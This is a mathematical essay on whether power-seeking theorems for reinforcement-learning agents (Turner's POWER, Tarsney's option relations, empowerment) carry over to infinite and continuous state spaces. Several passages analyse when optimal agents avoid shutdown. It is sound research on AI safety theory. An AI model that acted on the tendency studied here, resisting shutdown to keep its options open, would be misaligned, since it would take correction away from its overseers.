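Average reward requires stronger conditions. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk (2024) note in *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets* that optimal policies can fail to exist even with finitely many states, compact action sets and continuous transitions. For example, suppose the agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1/2 at every step. It enters a good terminal state worth 1 with probability a, enters a bad one worth 0 with probability a², and otherwise waits and earns nothing. Any fixed a above 0 leads to the good state with probability 1/(1 + a), so smaller choices are better, but a = 0 means waiting forever and earning nothing.

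Feinberg and colleagues give sufficient conditions for this case. Besides continuity, the main one concerns the gap in total discounted reward between starting in the best state and starting in a given state. This gap must stay bounded along at least one sequence of discount rates tending to 1. The chain violates this condition. Its gap for state 1 grows from about 5 at a discount rate of 0.9 to 19 at 0.99 and 199 at 0.9999.

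### From visit distributions to occupancy measures

On a continuous space, a robot with slightly random movements may spend no time at any exact point, so a visit distribution, which lists the time spent in each state, may be zero everywhere. An occupancy measure instead gives the discounted share of time spent in each region of states, or of state-action pairs. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (Nedergaard and Morales, 2026) describes it as generalising normalised state counts to infinite spaces. A policy's value is still a weighted total of rewards, calculated with an integral instead of a sum.

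*Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) proves that the occupancy measures available from a given starting state form a convex set, even on general spaces. For example, if the agent flips a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures. In a finite MDP the set has finitely many corners, and some corner is always optimal, but in an infinite MDP it can have infinitely many, and none of them need be optimal.

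The set is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences, only under certain conditions. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) proves compactness, which includes closure, under assumptions such as compact action sets. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2024), in *A note on weak compactness of occupation measures*, study the same question for MDPs in which the agent eventually enters an absorbing set. They point out that the answer depends on which of two common definitions of convergence for measures is used.

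The stopping chain shows how closure can fail. With discounting, stopping in state n puts a share γ^n of the time on the terminal state reached from n. This share goes to 0 as n grows, and the limit is the occupancy measure of never stopping. With average reward, that terminal state gets all the time, however large n is. The limit as n grows then gives every state a share of 0, so it is not a probability distribution.

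Jhaveri and colleagues note that policies may not converge even when their occupancy measures do. For example, suppose a corridor is divided into narrow strips, and a robot goes left in the odd strips and right in the even ones. If its starting position is uniformly random, then as the strips get narrower, the joint distribution of its position and first action approaches that of a robot that chooses its direction by flipping a coin. But at most positions, the prescribed action keeps switching between left and right.

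### The farsighted limit

Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable result, on one-state loops, concerns a fully patient agent. This is a safe idealisation in a finite MDP because some policy is optimal for every discount rate close enough to 1. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) discusses this property, called Blackwell optimality. Turner also proves that only finitely many different sets of optimal policies arise as the discount rate varies.

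In the stopping chain, the optimal policy changes infinitely many times as the discount rate approaches 1. Stopping in state n is best only for discount rates between 1 − 1/(n − 1)² and 1 − 1/n². This range is 0.889 to 0.9375 for state 4 and 0.988 to 0.99 for state 10. In any given state, a sufficiently patient agent continues, so the optimal policies converge state by state to the policy of never stopping, which earns nothing.

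The best action can also keep switching as γ approaches 1. Suppose an agent can shut down, which is worth 1/2 per step, or walk along an endless line. States on the line are worth 1 if their number has an odd number of digits (1 to 9, 100 to 999 and so on) and 0 otherwise. Scaled by 1 − γ, the return from walking is about 0.72 at γ = 0.997, 0.28 at 0.9997 and 0.72 again at 0.99997. Walking is therefore best at the first and third values, and shutting down is best at the second. The claim that a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown is neither true nor false in the limit, because the best action has no limit. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) proves that similar switching can occur in robust MDPs, where a policy has to do well under the worst of several possible transition probabilities.

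Different ways of taking the limit can also give different values. Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2010), in *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*, describe a point that starts at rest at position 0 and can accelerate but never brake. Restated in terms of rewards, the point earns 1 per unit of time between positions 1 and 2 and nothing elsewhere. Because it never slows down, it can't take longer to cross this stretch than it took to reach it.

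- Over a known, finite period, the best plan is to cross during the second half, which earns an average of 1/2 as the period grows.
- With discounting, the best scaled return tends to 1/4 as the agent becomes more patient.
- Over an infinite future, every single plan has an average of 0, because the point either never arrives or leaves for good.

Oliu Barton and Vigeral prove that the limits of the values for long periods and for patient discounting are equal if the values converge uniformly, meaning at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting state. Uniform convergence doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In the stopping chain, the values converge uniformly, but no policy has the highest average reward. *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives conditions, similar to those of Feinberg and colleagues, under which optimal policies for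 discounted rewards approach optimal policies for average reward.

Extending a result from γ = 1 to slightly lower discount rates may also fail. For POWER, Turner and colleagues justify this step with a bound on how fast POWER can change, but that bound grows with the number of states and gives no information when there are infinitely many. A claim about patient agents in an infinite state space therefore needs either a fixed discount rate below 1 or its own proof that the limit exists.

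## Measuring options that cannot be counted

The finite theorems match the options that two actions leave open and check which action has some left over. With infinitely many options, this comparison can fail. Suppose a robot must choose between a 1-metre track and a 4-metre track, and can then stop anywhere on the track it chose. Stretching the short track by a factor of 4 matches each of its positions with exactly one position on the long track, so neither has any left over. Most people would still say the long track offers more. To express this, a modeller needs something other than a count. The main candidates are inclusion, reachable volume, empowerment and POWER.

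### Inclusion

When one set of options includes another, the two can be compared without measuring either. If the agent can achieve everything after action A that it can achieve after action B, then A is at least as good as B under every reward function. Formally, the occupancy measures available after B are a subset of those available after A, and enlarging a set never lowers the supremum of the values in it. The argument works on any state space, whether or not an optimal policy exists, and needs no assumption about which goals are likely.

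For example, suppose a robot on the first metre of the 4-metre track can either lock a gate at the 1-metre mark or leave it open. If rewards depend only on the robot's position, leaving the gate open is at least as good for every reward function. But inclusion can't compare two separate tracks, because no position lies on both.

Tarsney applies inclusion to decision trees, where an agent's options are lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). One situation gives at least as much power as another if its set of lotteries contains the other's. To model ignorance about goals, Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly drawn utility function. The distribution of utility functions must treat all outcomes alike, give positive probability to every region with positive volume, and give probability 0 to complete indifference. Such an agent is strictly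 more likely to choose the situation with the larger set of lotteries. It may still choose the other situation, because its favourite lottery may be available in both.

Tarsney uses this result to support some familiar claims. An agent that survives can still do nothing, so it has at least the lottery it would have if it were destroyed. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so the information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to the agent.

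In an MDP where shutdown has its own reward, the argument about survival depends on whether reward is discounted or averaged. At γ = 0.9, an agent that delays shutdown by one step spends only 90% of its remaining discounted time in shutdown. A reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else therefore favours shutting down at once, and inclusion fails. With average reward, the delay does not lower the average, so inclusion holds as long as the agent can still shut itself down later.

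### Why interiority fails with infinitely many outcomes

Tarsney also defines a stronger relation, interiority, under which situation A is more powerful than situation B if every lottery available in B lies in the interior of the set available in A. A lottery is in the interior if every lottery within some positive distance of it is also in the set. An agent in A can then improve on any lottery in B by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes therefore chooses A, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

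This definition works only with finitely many outcomes. The lottery with the most room for change gives each of n outcomes a probability of 1/n, which allows shifts of up to 0.1 between any two of 10 outcomes but only 0.001 between any two of 1,000. With infinitely many outcomes, the probabilities still add up to 1, so for any ε > 0, some outcome has a probability below ε. Moving ε from that outcome to another leaves a negative probability, so the result isn't a lottery. This happens for every lottery, however small ε is, so the interior is empty and interiority never ranks one situation above another. The same argument covers a continuous range of outcomes, because one can divide it into infinitely many intervals.

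A modeller can recover part of the result with a weaker requirement. Suppose that after A the agent can follow any plan available after B and, with a fixed probability ε, replace the plan's result with any outcome it chooses. The best value after A is then at least (1 − ε) times the best value after B plus ε times the value of the best outcome. If utilities are bounded, A is strictly better than B unless the agent can already get arbitrarily close to the value of the best outcome after B.

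The condition is hard to meet because the same ε has to work for every one of infinitely many outcomes. An agent with discount factor γ that moves one step at a time along an endless line can spend at most a share γ^n of its discounted time in a state n steps away, so no fixed ε works.

### Comparing options that don't overlap

Tarsney extends both relations to options that don't overlap by allowing outcomes to be relabeled before the comparison. The strict result no longer holds for the extended form of inclusion. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, and the second lower lottery is an additional option. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down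 if it prefers the second, so the two directions are equally likely. The strict result still holds for the extended form of interiority, though the agent is no longer certain to choose the more powerful situation.

All four relations leave many pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can do better without further assumptions about goals. Suppose there are 10 outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that assigns utility 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the other gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which option a random agent is more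 likely to prefer depends on which kind of agent is more common.

Volume, empowerment and POWER each assign a number to every situation, so they rank every pair of situations. Tarsney's result implies that any such ranking mispredicts some random agents.

### Reachable volume

Volume generalises the idea that a longer track offers more options. The modeller measures the length, area or volume of the set of states that the agent can reach within some time. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, use this to make mobile robots safer. They estimate the volume of the positions that a robot can reach in a fixed time without a collision, and multiply the robot's usual reward for approaching its target by the logarithm of that volume. In simulations on 100 maps, a drone trained with the usual reward succeeded on 82%, and drones trained with the modified reward succeeded on 89% to 99%.

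However, volume depends on the coordinates. Suppose a 2-kilogram vehicle has two gears. It can hold any speed from 0 to 4 metres per second in low gear and any speed from 6 to 9 in high gear. Measured by speed, low gear offers more, with a range of 4 against 3. The vehicle's kinetic energy in joules equals the square of its speed, so low gear covers 0 to 16 joules and high gear covers 36 to 81. Measured by energy, high gear offers more, with a range of 45 against 16. Speed and energy describe the same states, and nothing in the dynamics favours either as the coordinate.

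Units matter as well. Daubt and Redder multiply the volume by a safety coefficient before taking the logarithm, and the drone's success rate was 99%, 92% and 89% with coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 10. Measuring volume in cubic centimetres instead of cubic metres has the same effect as multiplying the coefficient by a million. Comparing 3 extra metres of track with 5 extra degrees of temperature range also requires choosing how many degrees count as much as one metre.

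Volume is not a useful measure of some sets, whatever the coordinates. A shutdown state and a set of a thousand separate charging stations both have zero volume, so measured by volume, an agent has no more options at the stations than in shutdown. An endless track and half of it both have infinite length, even though the whole track contains the half and so can be ranked above it.

### Empowerment

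Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence later states, in bits. Suppose the agent tries to send messages to an observer who sees only the state of the world n steps later. Its empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the largest amount of information that its choice of actions can convey. In symbols, it is

the maximum of H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the actions, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions over actions. If the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach in n steps. An agent that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits.

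*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) explains why the definition of empowerment uses a maximum. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chose uniformly at random, its actions would convey almost no information, because the outcome would nearly always be the same. The maximising distribution gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so empowerment is 1 bit, the right value for two distinguishable options.

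Empowerment doesn't depend on coordinates, since the same actions remain distinguishable whether the observer records the vehicle's speed or its energy. It does depend on noise. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that if an agent can set a real number exactly and an observer can read it exactly, its decimal places can convey unlimited information. Empowerment is therefore typically infinite in a noiseless continuous world. The actions also need a limit, because an agent with unlimited force could make its choices distinguishable through any fixed amount of noise. *On the Finiteness of the Capacity of Continuous Channels* (2015) proves that channel capacity is finite under mild conditions on additive noise and on the average size of the inputs.

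Suppose the observer reads the robot's position on each track with an error spread evenly over an interval 10 centimetres wide. On the 1-metre track, the robot can stop at 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 100 centimetres, which gives 11 positions whose readings never overlap. No other scheme conveys more information, because the possible readings span only 110 centimetres, which is 11 times the width of the error interval. The capacity is therefore log2(11) bits, and the same reasoning gives log2(41) bits for the 4-metre track.

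| Width of the error | 1-metre track | 4-metre track | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 10 cm | 3.46 bits | 5.36 bits | 1.90 bits |
| 1 cm | 6.66 bits | 8.65 bits | 1.99 bits |
| 1 mm | 9.97 bits | 11.97 bits | 2.00 bits |

As the noise vanishes, both capacities grow without limit, but their difference tends to 2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the lengths. When the noise is small, comparing empowerment therefore amounts to comparing volumes in coordinates where the noise is the same size everywhere. The ranking of the vehicle's two gears depends on which coordinates those are. If the error is 0.1 metres per second at every speed, low gear has an empowerment of 5.36 bits and high gear 4.95. If the error is 1 joule at every energy, low gear has 4.09 bits and high gear 5.52. Empowerment replaces the choice of coordinates with a choice of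 noise. This helps if the noise comes from a real, testable sensor, but in an abstract model the noise is another free parameter.

Daubt and Redder derived their volume measure from empowerment. They wanted a measure for deterministic systems, so they dropped the noise term from the definition, leaving the logarithm of the reachable volume. Unlike empowerment, this quantity depends on the choice of coordinates.

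### Empowerment in practice

Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment for simulated machines, adding noise to the simulations' deterministic physics. One machine was a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in a single swing. At every step, the controller considered 125 sequences of three actions and moved towards the state with the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum up and balanced it, almost as directly as a controller designed for that goal. The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from many starting positions. A fallen bicycle stays where it is whatever the rider does, so its empowerment is zero.

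These results resemble the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but they don't show that agents with other goals would seek empowerment, because here the designers made it the objective. The results also relied on tuning the noise. Jung and colleagues report that with too little noise, every action sequence is distinguishable, so empowerment is close to its maximum in every state, while too much noise makes all actions hard to tell apart. They chose the noise level, time horizon and step size for each machine by trial and error.

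In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) also add noise to keep the capacity finite, and they interpret the result as the achievable volume of final states. Their simulated one-legged hopper was not instructed to recover from a fall, but it got up and settled into a crouch, which had higher empowerment than standing straight.

Dividing the space into cells avoids explicit noise but creates artefacts. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to different states. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which round to the same state. The agent therefore seems more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

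Empowerment also depends on which components of the state are included. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects these components. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the sensor includes the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box. If it doesn't, empowerment is the same everywhere. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the sensor records every past action, just as POWER is when the state includes a log of past actions.

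Empowerment is defined without reference to goals, so it can include influence that is irrelevant to any goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot assists a person who has one of four possible goals. The robot can let the person flip seven switches unrelated to any goal, which gives the person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. Or it can freeze the switches and let the person reach whichever goal they have, which gives only 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches, and the person never reaches the goal. Thorstad's Dreamland, with its many distinguishable sheep, would score highly for the same reason.

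Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so all influence over outcomes was relevant. Even there, empowerment had an average rank correlation of only 0.58 with a score that rises with the ability to attain goals, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Turner's case against empowerment

Turner and colleagues preferred POWER to empowerment as a measure of power. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. Its value may also not converge as the horizon grows. For example, suppose an agent can step from a hall into either of two rooms and must then return to the hall. Starting from the hall, its empowerment is 1 bit for an odd number of steps, because it can end up in either room, and 0 for an even number, because it can only end up in the hall.

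They also object that empowerment depends only on the state at the end of the horizon. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then leaves through one of two exits. In one building each room leads to a different exit, and in another both exits are open from either room. The agent can reach either exit in two steps in both buildings, so its empowerment is 1 bit in each, although only the second building lets it choose the room and the exit independently.

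Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the whole path instead of the final state might fix such cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do measure the whole path, but they still have to choose a horizon. In their example, the empowerment from the useless switches grows in proportion to the horizon.

### POWER with very many options

Unlike empowerment, POWER takes goals into account. With a large number of options, the shape of the reward distribution largely decides the result. Suppose the agent can reach any of n states in one step and stay there, and each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. POWER is then the expected value of the highest of n draws:

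| Number of options | Uniform rewards (0 to 1) | Standard normal rewards | Exponential rewards (mean 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 2.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 4.86 | 14.39 |

With uniform rewards, POWER is n/(n + 1) for n options, so going from a thousand options to a million raises it by less than 0.001. With normal rewards, POWER grows slowly but without bound. With exponential rewards, POWER grows with the logarithm of the number of options, as empowerment does, and each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 once there are many options.

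If the agent can reach infinitely many states in one step, POWER no longer distinguishes between option sets. With independent uniform rewards, the supremum is 1 with probability 1, so POWER is 1 for every infinite option set. With normal rewards, POWER is infinite for all of them. Turner and colleagues avoid infinite POWER by requiring bounded rewards, but all infinite option sets still have the same POWER when rewards are bounded.

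The two tracks fall between these cases if the modeller divides them into pieces with independent rewards. With uniform rewards and 10-centimetre pieces, the short track has a POWER of 10/11 and the long track 40/41, a difference of 0.067. With 1-millimetre pieces the difference is only 0.0007, and it tends to 0 as the pieces shrink. With exponential rewards, the difference instead tends to the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If the chance of a very high reward falls off more slowly than in an exponential distribution, as in a power law, the difference grows without limit. How much more the longer track offers therefore depends on how likely extreme rewards are.

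Saturation can also change a conclusion about behaviour. Suppose an agent with a discount rate of 0.99 can settle immediately in the best of 1,000 states, or spend one step in an intermediate state and then settle in the best of a million others. All rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. If they are uniform, the detour is optimal with probability about 10%, because the best of the 1,000 states is usually within a few thousandths of the maximum and a step in an average state loses about 0.005. If rewards are normal, the detour is optimal more than 99% of the time. A single step doesn't affect a fully patient agent's choice, so it takes the detour with probability about 99.9% in both cases, because the best of all 1,001,000 states is almost certainly among the million.

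POWER also counts options that the agent has no way of finding. Turner and colleagues note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win the lottery. So they define a second version of POWER that uses the policies an agent would actually adopt for each reward function, instead of the optimal ones. In their example, an agent can reach five final states, but reaching two of them takes one specific action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards and a fully patient agent, POWER is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the final states, and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five.

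This version can still distinguish between agents when the number of options is infinite. With uniform rewards, an agent that picks the best of the k states it knows how to reach, out of infinitely many, has a POWER of k/(k + 1), while an optimal agent has a POWER of 1. The measure then depends on what the agent knows as well as what its environment allows, so a claim about power-seeking has to specify both.

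## Relabeling infinitely many states

POWER cannot distinguish two infinite sets of options when rewards are independent, because the best of infinitely many draws is the same for both. The finite theorems also compare options by relabeling the states and counting how many reward functions favour each option. With infinitely many states, this count is often tied, and the result depends on which relabelings the modeller allows.

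### The vote over an infinite orbit

Suppose an agent starts in a hall that leads to two rooms and a shutdown state. The left room contains infinitely many one-state loops, L1, L2, L3 and so on, and the right room contains the loops R1, R2, R3 and so on. The agent can move from the hall to any loop or to shutdown in one step, and then stays there forever. At any discount rate above 0, its best choice is the state with the highest reward.

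A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit with one member for each state. Infinitely many members favour the left room, infinitely many favour the right room, one favours shutdown, and the one that rewards only the hall favours none of these.

Enlarging the right room doesn't give it more votes. Suppose the loops lie along two endless corridors, one per metre on the left and one per millimetre on the right, and the agent can still reach any of them in one step. The first 100 metres contain 100 loops on the left and 100,000 on the right. But we can pair the first loop on the left with the first on the right, the second with the second, and so on, with no loop left over, so the two rooms get equally many votes.

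In this orbit, one reward function favours shutdown and infinitely many favour the left room, but in some other orbits the two sets are the same size. Suppose the rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each goes to exactly one state. Shutdown is best whenever it has the reward of 1, however the other rewards are arranged. To count these arrangements, split the other states into pairs. In each pair, one can swap the two rewards or leave them alone, and every infinite sequence of these choices gives a different reward function. There are uncountably many such sequences, meaning that no numbered list can contain them all. The same reasoning applies to the reward functions that favour the left room. Both sets are therefore as large as the whole orbit, even though the left room has infinitely many loops.

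This also makes the margin between two options meaningless. In a small finite environment, Turner and Tadepalli prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit if the agent maximises average reward. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. In the orbit of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, at least a million times as many members favour the left room as favour shutdown. The reverse is also true, because a million copies of an infinite set together have the same size as one copy.

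A weak claim about shutdown still holds. In every orbit, at least as many members favour the left room as favour shutdown, and in some orbits strictly more favour the left room. But this no longer implies that the members favouring shutdown are a minority.

### When each room contains a copy of the other

The problem is worse for the comparison between the two rooms. Turner and colleagues prove their strict claim under the condition that, after the swap, the larger set has an option left over that is strictly best for some reward function. Each room meets this condition when treated as the larger set, because each contains a copy of the other, like the two endless corridors in the earlier example. Swapping L1 with R2, L2 with R4 and so on leaves loops over on the right, and swapping R1 with L2, R2 with L4 and so on leaves loops over on the left.

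Neither room can therefore lose the vote in any orbit, so they tie in every orbit, and the strict claim is false.

Under Thorstad's version of the condition, the strict claim holds if the smaller set does not contain a copy of the larger one. The two versions are equivalent for finite sets of options, but Thorstad's is safer for infinite sets because it correctly excludes the two rooms. It still applies to a room and shutdown, since a single state can't contain a copy of a room.

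Allowing only relabelings that move finitely many states doesn't avoid the problem. The orbits are still infinite, and no such relabeling can carry one infinite room into the other. Neither room then contains a copy of the other, so the theorem can't be used to compare them.

### The half of the theorem that carries over

The swap argument does survive if a probability distribution over reward functions replaces the count. Let A and B be two options, and say that a reward function favours one of them if that option has the strictly higher value. Suppose that a swap of states meets two conditions:

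1. The distribution is invariant under the swap. That is, any measurable set of reward functions has the same probability as the set one gets by applying the swap to each of its members.
2. The swap turns every reward function that favours B into one that favours A.

Then A is at least as likely to be favoured as B. To prove this, apply the swap to every reward function that favours B. The first condition implies that the resulting set has the same probability as the original one. The second implies that every function in the resulting set favours A, so the set's probability is at most the probability that A is favoured.

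The proof doesn't count anything, so it works for infinite and continuous state spaces. It also doesn't need an optimal policy to exist, because one can compare suprema. It requires the sets of reward functions that favour A and B to be measurable. If rewards vary continuously along a track, these sets are measurable because the supremum over the whole track equals the supremum over the rational positions, which are countable.

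The same argument gives the exact margin by which A is more likely to be favoured than B. It is the probability that a reward function favours A and still doesn't favour B after the swap. For example, suppose A offers two loops, B offers one, and all three have independent uniform rewards. The swap exchanges B's loop with one of A's. The margin is the probability that A's other loop has the highest reward, which is 1/3, and this matches the difference between the probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. With infinitely many options, the margin can be zero even if A has options left over.

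The finite theorems count the members of an orbit, which gives each member the same weight. Equal weights are invariant under any relabeling, so these theorems don't need to assume anything about the agent to get invariance. This is why the theorem of Turner and colleagues covers every starting distribution, including one that is certain to reward shutdown. The infinite version has to assume invariance, and that assumption needs a defense. It would fail, for example, if designers were more likely to reward states near a robot's charging station than equally numerous states far away.

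Tarsney already assumes invariance to model ignorance about an agent's goals, but only for finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, it may be impossible to treat all of them alike.

### No uniform probability on a countable orbit

A reward function that rewards a single state has a countably infinite orbit, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. A uniform probability distribution would give each member the same probability p. These probabilities would add up to infinity if p is greater than 0 and to 0 if p is 0. Since probabilities must add up to 1, no uniform distribution exists.

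If a distribution over reward functions is invariant under all relabelings of infinitely many states, it gives probability 0 to the reward functions that single out any finite number of states. It also gives probability 0 to the orbit of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because the reward of 1 would have to be equally likely to be in each state. So the premise that expresses ignorance about the agent's goals also rules out simple goals, such as reaching one particular state.

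Some uncountable orbits do have invariant distributions, but more than one. For example, the reward functions that give 1 to infinitely many states and 0 to infinitely many others all belong to one orbit. Tossing a fair coin for each state produces a member of this orbit with probability 1, and so does tossing a coin that gives 1 nine times out of ten. Both distributions are invariant under every relabeling, so symmetry doesn't determine which one to use.

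One way to restore a uniform distribution is to weaken the rules of probability. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that the probabilities of any list of mutually exclusive events, even an infinite one, add up to the probability that one of them occurs. A finitely additive probability only has to satisfy this for finite lists, so it can give each state a probability of 0 and the whole set a probability of 1.

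The most familiar example is density. To find the density of a set of states, one lists all the states, calculates the share of the first N that belong to the set, and takes the limit as N grows. Shutdown has density 0 in any list, because it is one state among infinitely many. The density of a room, however, depends on the order of the list:

- Alternating L1, R1, L2, R2 and so on gives each room a density of 1/2.
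- Listing one left-hand loop and then three right-hand loops, over and over, gives the left room 1/4 and the right room 3/4.
- Listing the loops in the two corridors by their distance from the hall gives the left room 1/1,001 and the right room 1,000/1,001.

The third order relies on distance, which makes no difference to an agent that can reach every loop in one step.

Changing the definition can't remove this dependence, because no finitely additive probability is invariant under every relabeling. Suppose we number the states and divide them into four classes by the remainder when their number is divided by 4. Each class is infinite, and so is the set of states outside it, so a relabeling can swap the class with that set. Invariance would therefore give each class a probability of 1/2, and the four probabilities would add up to 2 instead of 1.

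If we require invariance only under relabelings that move finitely many states, we can use any finitely additive probability that gives each single state probability 0. The left room can then have any probability from 0 to 1. This approach can therefore support the claim that the single rewarded state is almost certainly not shutdown, but it doesn't determine how likely that state is to be in the left room.

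### Exchangeable rewards

Countably additive distributions that treat all states alike do exist, and de Finetti's theorem describes all of them. The rewards of infinitely many numbered states are called exchangeable if relabeling finitely many of the states leaves the rewards' joint distribution unchanged. The theorem implies that exchangeable rewards have the same distribution as rewards drawn in two stages. The first stage picks a probability distribution at random, and the second draws every state's reward independently from it. For example, one might pick a coin from a bag of differently biased coins and then toss it once for each state.

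Two rooms with infinitely many loops therefore always have the same supremum, even if one has a thousand times as many loops per metre as the other, just as they have the same POWER when rewards are independent. The supremum is the top of the range of the distribution picked in the first stage, or infinity if that range has no top.

Finite sets of options do much worse. The table compares an infinite room with shutdown for three possible results of the first stage.

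| Distribution of each reward | Supremum in an infinite room | Chance that shutdown matches it | Is there a best state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Standard normal | Infinite | 0 | No |
| 0 or 1, by a fair coin toss | 1 | 1/2 | Yes, infinitely many |

Shutdown can match the room only if the top value has positive probability. If each state has the top value with probability p, a set of k options contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and otherwise the set is worse than the room. If p is 0, any finite set is worse with probability 1, whether it is shutdown alone or a room with a billion loops. With uniform rewards, though, the best of a billion loops falls short of the supremum by only about one billionth on average.

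This result about shutdown is much stronger than the finite one. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown was the best choice about 24% of the time in the eight-state environment. With infinite rooms it is never strictly best, because an exchangeable distribution over infinitely many states gives each room infinitely many independent chances of a high reward. An exchangeable distribution over n states can instead place a single prize at random, so that shutdown holds it with probability 1/n. No such distribution exists for infinitely many states.

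However, the result is not about optimal policies. In the first two rows of the table, no best state exists, so the optimality probability is 0 for going left, going right and shutting down. With uniform rewards, the probabilities become sensible if the agent accepts any state within 0.05 of the supremum. Each room then contains an acceptable state with probability 1, and shutdown is acceptable with probability 5%. This doesn't work with normal rewards, because the supremum is infinite and no state is within a finite distance of it.

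### Limits of growing finite models

A modeller could instead keep the environment finite, calculate the answer, and let the number of states grow. Suppose the right room has n loops and the left room has m, with independent rewards from the same continuous distribution. Each loop is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best loop is on the right with probability n/(n + m). The limit depends on how the two rooms grow:

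| How the rooms grow | Limiting probability that the best loop is on the right |
|---|---|
| n = m | 1/2 |
| n = 10m | 10/11 |
| n = m² | 1 |

In all three rows, the rooms grow into the same infinite environment, with countably many loops on each side. But in that environment the rooms tie, and with a continuous distribution neither contains a best loop. The limit of the finite answers is therefore not the answer for the infinite environment, and the infinite environment doesn't determine which limit to use. The result for shutdown is more robust, because its probability of being the best state, 1/(n + m + 1), tends to 0 in every row, as long as the modeller doesn't also split shutdown into a growing number of states.

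The same problem affects grids on continuous spaces. If we divide a 1-metre track and a 4-metre track into 1-centimetre pieces with independent rewards, the best piece is on the long track with probability 400/500, or 80%. If we use 10-centimetre pieces on the long track but keep 1-centimetre pieces on the short one, the probability is 40/140, or about 29%. Equal spacing, though the obvious choice, assumes that each metre of either track has the same number of independent rewards.

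Sometimes the environment determines the rate of growth. Suppose the agent has to walk down one of two endless corridors, one step at a time, and earns nothing until it settles in a loop. The left corridor has one loop at every distance and the right corridor has two. All loops have independent uniform rewards, and the discount rate γ is below 1. A loop n steps away with reward x is worth γ^n × x, up to a constant factor.

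At every distance, the right corridor has two draws for each one in the left corridor, so its best loop is distributed like the better of two independent copies of the left corridor's best loop. An optimal loop exists at every discount rate below 1 because the value of distant loops shrinks to 0, and it is in the right corridor with probability 2/3. Relabelings must now preserve the loops' distances, so the right corridor contains a copy of the left one but not vice versa.

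As γ approaches 1, the probability stays at 2/3. But for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, both corridors have a supremum of 1, so they tie. A claim that patient agents prefer the larger of two infinite regions can therefore be correct for every discount rate below 1 and fail for agents that care only about average reward.

### Which relabelings to allow on a continuum

Relabeling can cause more problems on a continuous track than on a numbered list of states. A one-to-one rearrangement may scatter neighbouring points in any way, and it may turn a simple set into a non-measurable one, to which one can't consistently assign a length. *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) proves that if a set of measurable functions on the interval from 0 to 1 contains every rearrangement of each of its members, then every function in it is constant, except possibly on a set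 of length zero.

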